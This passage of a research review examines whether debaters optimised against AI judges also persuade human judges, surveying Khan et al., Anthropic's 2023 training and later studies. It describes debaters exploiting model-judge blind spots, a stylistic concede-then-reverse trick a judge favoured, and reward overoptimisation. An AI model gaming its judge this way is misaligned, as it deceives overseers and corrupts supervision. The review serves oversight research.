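# Transfer of persuasiveness from AI judges to human judges in debate training

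## What would it mean for persuasiveness to carry over from a model judge to a person?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two language models argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks one, and training rewards the model that argued for the chosen answer. During training, the judge is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Debaters trained this way get better at persuading the model judge. They may or may not get better at persuading people, since some of what they learn could be tricks that work only on that model.

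### The proposal and its judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit of training on human feedback, which is that a person must be able to recognise a good output. Someone who could not program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may also need help judging whether the alleged flaw is real. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the person to settle.

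In an example from Irving and colleagues, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate raises the passport problem, so the judge does not have to think of it unprompted. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded whether this is true as an empirical question for each setting. They also worried that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that strong debaters would probably learn strategies that use this bias, for better or worse.

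The first debate experiment, in 2018, used a model as the judge. It used images of handwritten digits because language models were still too weak for such experiments, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The debaters saw the whole digit and revealed six pixels, one at a time, to a small image classifier that chose between their claims. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate.

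Irving and colleagues also expected human time to run short in language debates. They proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. They argued that this predictor could be weaker than the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating, and that researchers could test it by showing the same debates to the predictor and to people. But this test measures agreement only on the debates that exist when someone runs it, and further training changes the debates.

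Two later experiments used model judges without training them on human verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, prompted general-purpose language models to act as judges. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge trained on the correct answers. Neither procedure ties the model's preferences to people's, beyond whatever resemblance the model picked up in its earlier training. There is reason to doubt that this resemblance is close. Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that language models react to inconsequential features, such as which debater spoke last.

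### Arguing about a story the judge cannot read

Testing debate requires a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information withheld from the judge, so that knowing more substitutes for thinking better.

That information usually comes from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Hired writers read whole passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and wrote questions with four answer options. Some annotators then answered with unlimited time, while others had 45 seconds per question to skim or search the passage. The HARD subset, roughly half of the 6,737 questions, consists of those that most of the hurried group got wrong. By majority vote, people who had read the passage answered 93.5% of a sample correctly, and 89.1% of the HARD questions in it.

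*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced hidden-text debate, in which the debaters can read the passage and the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues used it with science-fiction stories and cut each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two models argue for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Without a debate, people picked the right option 60% of the time and a model judge 48%, so judges learn nearly everything they know about the story from the debaters.

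To keep debaters from making up the story, they have to put quotations in special tags, and a program compares each one with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The program marks exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones. The program checks only the wording, so a genuine sentence quoted out of context still passes.

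A human judge in this set-up is usually a paid annotator who reads the same transcript as the model judge, without seeing the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges gave probabilities instead of just picking an answer, which let them indicate when a debate hadn't helped.

### Win rate, Elo rating and judge accuracy

In this literature, persuasiveness is how often a judge picks the answer a debater argues for, whether or not that answer is correct. Khan and colleagues have two debaters argue over a set of questions, then swap sides and argue again, because some answers are easier to defend than others. They measure persuasiveness as a debater's average win rate across both assignments.

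To compare many debaters they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the skill scores that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the formula for the first one is

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. A lead of 100 points raises the expected win rate to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers set one debater's rating to zero and measure the others relative to it. The formula has no term for the judge, but the win rates that go into it come from one judge's decisions. A different judge can produce different ratings from the same transcripts, so a statement such as "this debater gained 100 Elo" is incomplete without the judge's identity.

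Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when the debaters are equally strong, which in practice means they are two copies of the same model. Unlike win rate and Elo, it can only be measured with an answer key.

The comparison protocol is consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it. Half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so if they convinced the judge every time, the judge would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

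### Ways to optimise against a judge

The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N arguments from a model and keeps the one that a scoring model, called the preference model, rates most persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debater drafts 16 arguments per turn. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which has no access to the story, reads each draft next to a placeholder reply from the opponent. The draft's score is the probability that GPT-4-Turbo gives to the debater's answer. The debater's weights do not change.

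People cannot rate all the drafts because there are too many. With sixteen drafts per debater in each of three rounds, a debate between two debaters needs 96 ratings, and 400 questions need 38,400. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in their whole project, which took annotators more than a thousand hours.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes self-play training, in which a single model writes an argument for each answer and a model judge reads both. The reward for the winning argument is the gap between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the losing argument gets the same amount as a penalty. Over many questions, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it shifts towards arguments that win.

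Preference optimisation reaches a similar end with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), train on pairs of responses, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). If π is the model's probability for a response and π₀ that of a frozen copy of the original model, training minimises

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how tightly the model stays near its starting point. The effect is to make preferred responses likelier and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model and without drawing new samples during training. Applied to debate, the two responses are arguments and the model judge decides which of them is w.

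### Level, order and truth

The claim that persuasiveness "transfers" from model judges to people can mean three different things. It can mean that people side with a debater more often after it is optimised than before. It can also mean that people rank a set of debaters in the same order as the model judge does, or that people pick the correct answer more often as the debaters grow more persuasive.

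The invented figures in the table illustrate the difference between level and order. The table shows the share of debates that each of three versions of a debater wins against the same fixed opponent.

| Debater | Model judge | People, case A | People, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Light optimisation | 60% | 63% | 51% |
| Heavy optimisation | 70% | 57% | 52% |

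In case A, both optimised debaters win over more people than the original did, so the level of persuasiveness has carried over. The order has not, because people prefer the lightly optimised debater to the heavily optimised one. In case B, people rank the debaters in the same order as the model does, but almost none of the gain in persuasiveness carries over to them. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings would still look perfect in case B, because it doesn't measure the size of the gain.

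A judge's accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's skill at defending correct answers and its skill at defending wrong ones, so a debater can become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it has the correct answer, a debate against a copy of itself should give a judge accuracy of 64%. Optimisation might then add 140 points in total across the two roles, raising the debater's average rating by 70. If each role gains 70 points, the gap stays at 100 and accuracy at 64%. If 120 of the points go to defending correct answers, the gap grows to 200 and accuracy rises to 76%. If 120 go to defending wrong answers, the gap disappears and accuracy falls to 50%.

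Khan and colleagues found that when the judge was a model, its accuracy rose with persuasiveness in debate and fell with persuasiveness in consultancy. This pattern may not hold for human judges, even with debaters they do find more persuasive.

The distinctions also determine what an experiment must include. To test level, people must judge a debater both with and without the optimisation. To test order, people and the model judge must rate the same set of several debaters. To test truth, the experiment needs debaters of different strengths and an answer key. An experiment that shows people only its most optimised debater measures human accuracy, which may be useful, but it doesn't answer any of the three questions.

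### An illustration of partial transfer

The following example uses assumed numbers to illustrate how much of a gain in persuasiveness should carry over to people if they only partly agree with the model judge.

Suppose that a debater can write many different arguments for one answer, and that the model judge's ratings of these arguments and people's ratings of them are jointly normal with correlation r. Best-of-16 samples 16 arguments and keeps the one with the highest model rating. On average, that rating is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which follows from an exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). People's rating of the same argument is on average 1.77 × r standard deviations above their mean, or 0.88 if r is 0.5.

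The formula is a standardised version of a result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). That paper models the rating being optimised as the true rating plus independent noise. Selecting for a high rating therefore selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances.

The selected argument's advantage is easier to picture as a win rate than in standard deviations. If each judge compares the selected argument with a single unselected one that has the same spread of ratings, and picks whichever it rates higher, the model judge picks the selected argument 16 times out of 17.

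| Correlation r | Gain on the people's scale | People side with the selected argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | about 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | about 74% |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | about 87% |
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 94% |

The benefit grows slowly with N. The expected maximum rises from 1.03 for four draws to 2.51 for a hundred, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that it never exceeds the square root of 2 log N.

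The relevant r is the correlation between model and human judgments of arguments for the same answer to the same question. Across questions, people and models may agree closely just because some answers are easy to defend, but that agreement doesn't help best-of-N, which never chooses between questions.

In this picture, some of the gain in the model's ratings carries over to people's ratings as long as the correlation r is above zero. The order is also fully preserved, because stronger selection on the model's ratings leads to higher ratings from people on average, even when r is small. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the ratings follow bell curves.

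### Why the picture fails under strong optimisation

A correlation describes the whole range of arguments, while best-of-N uses only the top of it. With N at 16, about four selected arguments in five come from the top tenth of the model's ratings. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with N at 64, about half come from the top hundredth. The transfer to people depends on whether they and the model judge still agree about these top-rated arguments, and a correlation over ordinary samples is weak evidence of that.

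Gui and colleagues found that when rating errors are normally distributed, selecting the highest-rated of N candidates keeps improving true quality as N grows. When the errors have heavy tails, true quality first rises and then falls back to the average of an unselected sample. In a debate, a heavy tail would mean that the model judge greatly overrates a few arguments that exploit its particular weaknesses. Once N is large enough for such arguments to turn up, a very high rating is better evidence of an exploit than of a good argument. A higher correlation between ratings and true quality delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. Selection can even do worse than a random pick if the ratings are noisiest for the poorest candidates.

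Gui and colleagues found few such failures across 65 pairings of a real task with a learned reward model, and all of them were in code generation. They used pools of 32 responses per prompt. Because they measured correctness, the result applies to persuasion only by analogy, but it suggests that a collapse at best-of-16 should not be the default expectation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also support the bell-curve picture in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that optimising against a learned judge behaves much like choosing among normal draws with noisy preferences, but that the judge's training data limits the gain. Let K be how far optimisation moves the model from its starting point, and M the number of comparisons that trained the judge. The true gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Once K passes roughly log M,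 more optimisation adds no true gain, and increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. It is unclear what M would be for a judge that never trained on human verdicts about debates.

Reinforcement learning makes transfer less certain still, because it changes which arguments the debater writes. Best-of-16 only picks among arguments the original model might have written, but training can lead a model to write arguments the original would almost never have produced, and nobody has measured r on those. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for people, and then optimised responses against the small ones. The larger model's score rose at first and later fell, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. They attributed the fall mainly to responses moving outside the range the small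 models had been trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the optimised model then writes answers so long that this is no longer true.

In debate, unlike in these single-model experiments, an opponent can win by exposing the trick. How much this safeguard helps depends on the judge, because training rewards the opponent for exposing the trick only if the model judge changes its verdict as a result. The weakness that lets the trick work may also lead the judge to dismiss the objection.

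## Which debate experiments optimised against a model judge, and which had people judge?

To measure whether persuasiveness transfers from AI judges to human judges, researchers have to optimise debaters against a model judge and then show the resulting arguments to people. Most debate experiments do only one of these. Khan and colleagues did both in 2024, using best-of-N and related methods that leave the debater's weights unchanged. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that trained a debater's weights against a model judge and then had people decide its debates.

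### Anthropic's 2023 training experiment

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan. The debaters and the judge were all language models, fine-tuned from Claude 2. Each debater read the story and wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's. Radhakrishnan chose this format because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other. A debater could rebut objections it expected but couldn't respond to what its opponent wrote, so the format lost much of the protection against tricks that an opponent should provide.

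For example, if the judge's logits (the raw scores that set the reward) were 2.0 for answer A and 0.5 for answer B, the judge would give A a probability of 82%. The argument for A would get a reward of 1.5 and the argument for B a reward of -1.5. The gap between logits has no upper limit, so making the judge more certain could increase the reward even for an argument that had already won. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a separate scoring model, but got similar results without it.

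The judge trained in parallel with the debaters, learning to predict the correct answer from the two arguments in a random share of the debates. The debaters therefore faced a judge that kept changing. In initial runs without this step, the debater picked up a stylistic habit that the judge strongly favoured. When defending a wrong answer, it would concede that the correct one seemed right at first glance, then assert that a closer look supported its own. Radhakrishnan reports that training the judge solved the problem. The habit may have exploited a weakness specific to that judge, but conceding a point before reversing it is also a familiar way of persuading people, and he didn't test the habit on people.

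The debater's Elo rating rose over 50 steps of reinforcement learning, and best-of-N raised it further. The gain from best-of-N was close to guaranteed, because the same judge picked the best draft and decided the winner. When a reader pointed this out, Radhakrishnan agreed that the result was basically a sanity check.

On 500 held-out questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% before the judge's training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A comparison judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement didn't come from learning to guess the answers. These figures pool debaters of different strengths. The judge's own training made it more accurate, but facing more persuasive debaters did not clearly help. Radhakrishnan found no strong trend when he plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, and thought this probably reflected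 the limited abilities of the models of the time.

No human judges took part. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them. He thought the debater was learning to find better evidence and better ways to argue for its answer. This is some evidence that training did not produce gibberish that only a model would rate highly, but it doesn't show how often someone who hasn't read the story would side with the trained debater. He listed experiments with human judges among the next steps.

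### The assumption that model judges can stand in for people

Sam Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University and Anthropic, presented these results in December 2023. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), he reported that the debaters had improved by 100 Elo points, meaning they would win about 64% of debates against the original version. He said the team was not using human judges yet. On one slide, he called model judges likely "a good proxy for humans during training".

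He offered no measurement for this, and the experiment could not have produced one. The human judges in Bowman's proposal also differ from the paid annotators who usually judge debates. They would be a small group of people who train extensively on questions with known answers, check every piece of evidence and refuse to decide when neither side has made its case. A trick that works on an annotator might fail on them, so a model judge that is a good proxy for one group isn't necessarily a good proxy for the other.

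An audience member worried that debaters would learn to hide their mistakes in the blind spots of human judges. Bowman accepted that this was a real concern, but suspected that careful judges would eventually stop falling for a fallacy if someone kept pointing it out. A model judge may have different blind spots, and debaters trained against it would have no incentive to learn tricks that work only on people.

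### Other experiments with model judges only

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

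The debater, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote four drafts per turn and picked the one it rated most persuasive. Using a single draft did not substantially reduce judge accuracy, even though choosing among four seemed to raise the debater's Elo rating. Kenton and colleagues regarded this selection method, called best-of-N, as a proxy for training, so they took the result as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

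They also compared the persuasiveness of five debaters (four models and a best-of-4 version of the strongest) in 512 pairings, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. On the tasks with a hidden text, stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy. On the tasks without one, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy did not clearly rise with debater strength. All five were more persuasive when defending correct answers. But most of the variation in strength came from using different models, so the result is little evidence of what happens when one model is optimised harder.

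Both Gemini judges gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a judge favours text from its own family of models. If so, an Elo rating partly measures how much the debater resembles the judge, and there is no obvious reason why that part would carry over to human judges. Kenton and colleagues left a study with human judges to future work.

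Later experiments did train debaters, also without human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used self-play training, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning against a weaker model with fixed weights. The second paper also discusses Wells and colleagues, who trained against a weaker model judge in 2026, and Gould and colleagues, who used best-of-N instead of training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) neither trained the debaters nor used human judges.

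People had a more limited role in *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used expert judgments to evaluate its automatic scorer, InspireScore. The scorer rates debates for emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance, and also checks facts and logic. Its ratings correlated 44% more strongly with expert judgments than those of existing methods did. Wang, Li and colleagues then trained a debater with DPO, using the higher-scoring of two responses as the preferred one. The correlation supports the scorer, but doesn't establish that experts would prefer the trained debater, whose responses may exploit the scorer's remaining errors. *InspireDebate* reports that the trained system outperformed baseline models by 57%, but it measures this with InspireScore, the same scorer that guided the training.

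### Experiments with human judges

People judged every session in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Its 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges and completed 413 debates and consultancies. Judges learned the correct answer after each session, so they had more practice and feedback than a typical annotator. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

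This GPT-4 was prompted to debate but not optimised for persuasiveness, and people found it a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much evidence per round as the human debaters, often repeated quotations, and engaged less with its opponent's points. It was especially bad at arguing for wrong answers. As consultants arguing for the wrong answer, people deceived the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. The judge was right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the correct one (74%). Optimisation therefore had plenty of room to make such a debater more persuasive to people.

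The errors in the human debates suggest what an optimised debater might exploit. The judges reached about two dozen wrong verdicts, some with more than one cause. In 38% of these the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, in 29% the dishonest debater played to a false intuition, and in 8% rhetoric or style swayed the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warned that dishonest debaters might have winning strategies its participants never found. It called for more optimisation pressure on debaters to find out, and the training experiments since then have applied it with model judges.

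Two later experiments also used human judges without optimising the debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged AI debates about COVID-19 and climate change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people made 507 decisions about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters.

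### Competitive debating

The aim of competitive debating is to persuade an audience, whether or not the question has a correct answer. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built Agent4Debate, in which four agents cooperate to research, plan, write and review speeches. They collected 200 debates and calculated two Elo rankings, one from an automatic judge based on GPT-4o-mini and one from three experienced human judges. Comparing the rankings can show whether people and a model rank debaters in the same order, but it does not measure transfer from optimisation, because Agent4Debate was not optimised against the automatic judge.

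*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares Agent4Debate with TreeDebater, which comes closer to optimising against a model judge. Before a debate, TreeDebater generates possible arguments and replies, and scoring models rate them. It lowers an argument's score according to how strong the opponent's best reply would be, and uses the scores to help choose what to say. It then revises each speech in response to comments from a simulated audience. The model's weights don't change, but automatic evaluators influence which arguments listeners hear.

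People voted before and after listening to full debates. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, 46% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater's side and 13% towards Agent4Debate's. With DeepSeek-V3, the shares were 40% and 30%, but listeners rated TreeDebater's rebuttals and closing speeches as slightly less persuasive than Agent4Debate's. The samples were small. There were eight debates in the first comparison and fourteen in the second, with three listeners for each debate.

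The two systems also differ in how they plan and how they keep to the time limit, so the results can't isolate the effect of optimising against automatic evaluators. In a comparison of single speeches, one listener who preferred Agent4Debate's rebuttal called TreeDebater's "too mean", which hints at a mismatch between the automatic evaluators and human listeners. Wang, Ye and colleagues attributed the more emotional tone to the simulated audience's feedback and noted that other listeners found it more convincing.

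### The studies side by side

| Study | Optimisation | Model judge or scorer used for it | Human judges | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | None | None | Yes | Judge accuracy and calibration |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Self-play training, best-of-N | Claude 2, trained in parallel | None | Elo, judge accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Best-of-N and related methods | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | Elo, judge accuracy |
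| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Best-of-4 | Gemini Pro 1.5 | None | Elo, judge accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Self-play training | Language model | None | Judge accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | None | None | Yes | Separate Elo rankings from people and a model |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | None | None | Yes | Judge accuracy |
| Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) | DPO | InspireScore | Experts, to check the scorer | InspireScore ratings |
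| Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) | Argument scoring and revision of speeches | Scoring models and simulated audience | Yes | Persuasiveness ratings, shifts in votes |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | None | None | None | How well the judge recognised correct answers |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | None | None | Yes | Accuracy before and after debate |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed | None | Debater and judge accuracy |

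Cost is one reason for the lack of human judges in experiments with trained debaters. Another is that some researchers no longer expect people to judge the debates. A Google DeepMind post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, has people design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol, while a model judges the debates during training. Transfer still matters here because the auditors may have to read arguments from debaters trained to persuade a model.

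The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments up to 2024, expected people to have a larger role. He said models were not yet very good at judging or debating, and that making debate work would probably take many people in the loop and as much investment as companies already put into training on human feedback.

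## Were people more persuaded by the debaters that model judges rated higher?

People's judgments only partly matched the model ratings in one small experiment, reported in an appendix to the 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues. People found the debater with the highest model rating more persuasive than two lower-rated ones. But they responded to those two in much the same way, even though the gap between their ratings was larger than the gap between the top two. The paper's main human trial used only the strongest debater, so it can't show whether people and models agree about which debaters are persuasive.

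### The tournament that produced the ratings

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters wrote a single draft per turn, while others used best-of-N with up to 32 drafts. A third group used critique-and-refinement. A critic model that had read the story wrote several short critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the one that looked most helpful, and the debater used it to rewrite the argument. A few debaters combined best-of-N with critique-and-refinement.

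The debaters then met in a Swiss-style tournament, a format from chess that pairs players with similar records. Each debater played four matches of 291 questions, for 40 matches in total. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches as they happened, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 later judged the same transcripts. The researchers chose the Elo ratings that best predicted the win rates, with single-draft Claude 2.1 fixed at zero.

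The choice of language model affected the ratings more than the optimisation did. All three judges ranked GPT-4-Turbo with 16 or 32 drafts in the top two places and single-draft GPT-3.5 last. Best-of-N helped more than critique-and-refinement, but for GPT-4-Turbo the benefit levelled off after 16 drafts. Higher-rated debaters also had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, which is why the model judge became more accurate.

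Optimisation had a modest effect on a single model. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts never debated its single-draft version, but their results against other debaters give a rough estimate of the gap. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the optimised version comes out ahead by about 73 or 85 Elo points, depending on which chain of opponents is used to compare them. It would therefore win about 60% to 62% of debates between the two. No human experiment compared these two debaters, so it is not known whether the gain carries over to human judges.

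### What the human trial measured

The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits practised for a week on easier questions, seeing the correct answer after each one, then spent another week on 24 harder questions without feedback. The researchers then dropped those whose verdicts agreed least with everyone else's and those who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. This method avoids selecting judges by their accuracy on the hard questions, but it probably removes people with unusual reactions to an argument, so the remaining judges may agree with one another more than a random group would.

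In the test phase, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Every debater and consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts. Each judge read a newly generated transcript, so the results do not depend on a few lucky or unlucky debates.

| What the judge had to go on | People | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

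Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both model and human judges, although the 60% baseline for people came from a different batch of 24 questions. People did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. Debate has since outperformed consultancy on other subjects too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, the gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics.

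The model judge was right 54% of the time in consultancy, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it was right in about 94% of cases when the consultant argued for the correct answer and about 14% when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Because the judge sided with consultants so often, better consultants had little room to win more. Its verdicts are therefore a poor guide to which consultants would persuade people, who were much harder to fool.

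None of the accuracy figures for debate measures persuasiveness. Both sides were copies of the same model, so its average win rate had to be 50%, however persuasive it was.

### Three debaters with different ratings

The appendix experiment tested two lower-rated debaters. In January 2024, the same pool of judges gave 519 verdicts on 32 new questions, and the researchers compared the results with those for the strongest debater. The expected win rates below are calculated with the Elo formula.

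| Debater | Drafts per turn | Elo rating | Expected win rate against the next debater down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 | 141 | 59% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 | 79 | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | −60 | |

Khan and colleagues found that people were much less persuaded by the two lower-rated models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than by GPT-4-Turbo, and that the results for those two were very similar. Human accuracy in debates was also lower with either of them than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. If people shared the model judges' preferences, Claude 2.1 should have come out closer to GPT-4-Turbo than to GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that people and models would rank debaters differently and "differ in what they are persuaded by".

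They inferred persuasiveness from the consultancies, by comparing how often judges were right with an honest consultant and with a dishonest one. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the correct answer and 60% of the time when it defends the wrong one. They have then sided with the consultant in 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, an average of 65%. In general,

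share of judges who side with the consultant = 50% + (accuracy with honest consultants − accuracy with dishonest consultants) / 2

The gap in accuracy is therefore a valid measure of persuasiveness, but only of persuasiveness without an opponent. A consultant can leave out a passage that would undermine its case, but a debater has to expect its opponent to quote it. The ratings of 141, 79 and −60 came from debates, so the comparison is between how people responded to consultancy and how models responded to debate. The two debaters could be equally persuasive to people as consultants and still differ in debates.

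The consultancies also differed in who asked the questions. People read finished transcripts in which each consultant, whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4-Turbo, had answered questions from another copy of the same model. A weak questioner could have made a weak consultant look more convincing than a better questioner would have.

The debates in the appendix experiment don't solve the problem, because they were also between copies of the same model. Human judges were similarly accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which suggests that the two models had a similar advantage when defending the correct answer. But one could still beat the other in most debates. The three debaters never debated each other, either in front of human judges or in the model tournament. Their ratings are comparable only because they faced some of the same opponents or were linked through one or two other debaters.

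The experiment also cannot separate the effect of optimisation from that of the underlying model, because no debater appeared both with and without optimisation. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 both used 16 drafts, so the difference between them comes from the models. Claude 2.1 differs from each of them in both model and optimisation.

The verdicts on GPT-4-Turbo came from other batches of questions, which may have been easier or harder. This matters less for the comparison between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, since people judged both on the same batch. The main weakness of that comparison is the small number of verdicts. If the 519 verdicts were spread evenly over two debaters and two protocols, each combination had about 130, and the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be about ten percentage points. There could therefore be a moderate difference between the two debaters despite their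 "very similar" results.

### One model judge also saw little difference

The tournament data complicate the conclusion that people and models differ, because the three model judges also disagreed with each other about the two lower-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues published the debaters' win rates under each judge across all 40 matches.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged, Claude 2.1 with four drafts won 59.9% of its debates against single-draft Claude 2.1, and GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts won 42.3% against the same opponent. When GPT-3.5 judged the same transcripts, the figures were 54.9% and 52.7%. The Elo formula converts these win rates into a rating gap between the two debaters. It can also estimate the gap between the top two debaters, because each played against Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts.

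| Model judge | GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Claude 2.1 | Claude 2.1's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63 | 124 |
| Claude 2.1 | 65 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 15 |

These estimates are rough, each with a sampling error of perhaps 20 points, and they use only four of the 40 matches, but the pattern is clear enough. All three judges' verdicts gave about the same gap between the top two debaters, but only GPT-4-Turbo's gave a much larger gap between the lower two. GPT-3.5 ranked those two next to each other, in 13th and 14th place. Khan and colleagues say the rating of 141 covers all their model judges, but the published gaps of 62 and 139 fit GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts best.

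People's reactions therefore resemble GPT-3.5's and conflict with GPT-4-Turbo's, so the experiment is better evidence that people disagree with GPT-4-Turbo than that they disagree with language models in general. The resemblance doesn't mean that people judge as GPT-3.5 does. GPT-3.5 was a poor judge that gave most debaters similar ratings, probably because it often missed the difference between good and bad arguments, while people were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

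GPT-4-Turbo's judgments matter most for the question of transfer because it also chose the drafts. If selection mainly produced tricks that work on GPT-4-Turbo, the debater with more selection should do better with GPT-4-Turbo than with people. GPT-4-Turbo chose from 16 drafts for GPT-3.5 and four for Claude 2.1, yet GPT-3.5 did relatively better with people. The disagreement between GPT-4-Turbo and people therefore doesn't look like the result of judge-specific exploits. It more likely comes from some difference between the two debaters' writing that affects GPT-4-Turbo's judgments more than people's, though the data can't identify it.

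### Did people notice when the same model was optimised harder?

Before the test phase, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with the same judges to improve the set-up and try out new debaters. The debaters in these experiments all used some version of GPT-4, but the amount of optimisation varied widely.

| Experiment | How the debaters produced each argument | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One draft | 567 |
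| 2 | Best of 4 | 152 |
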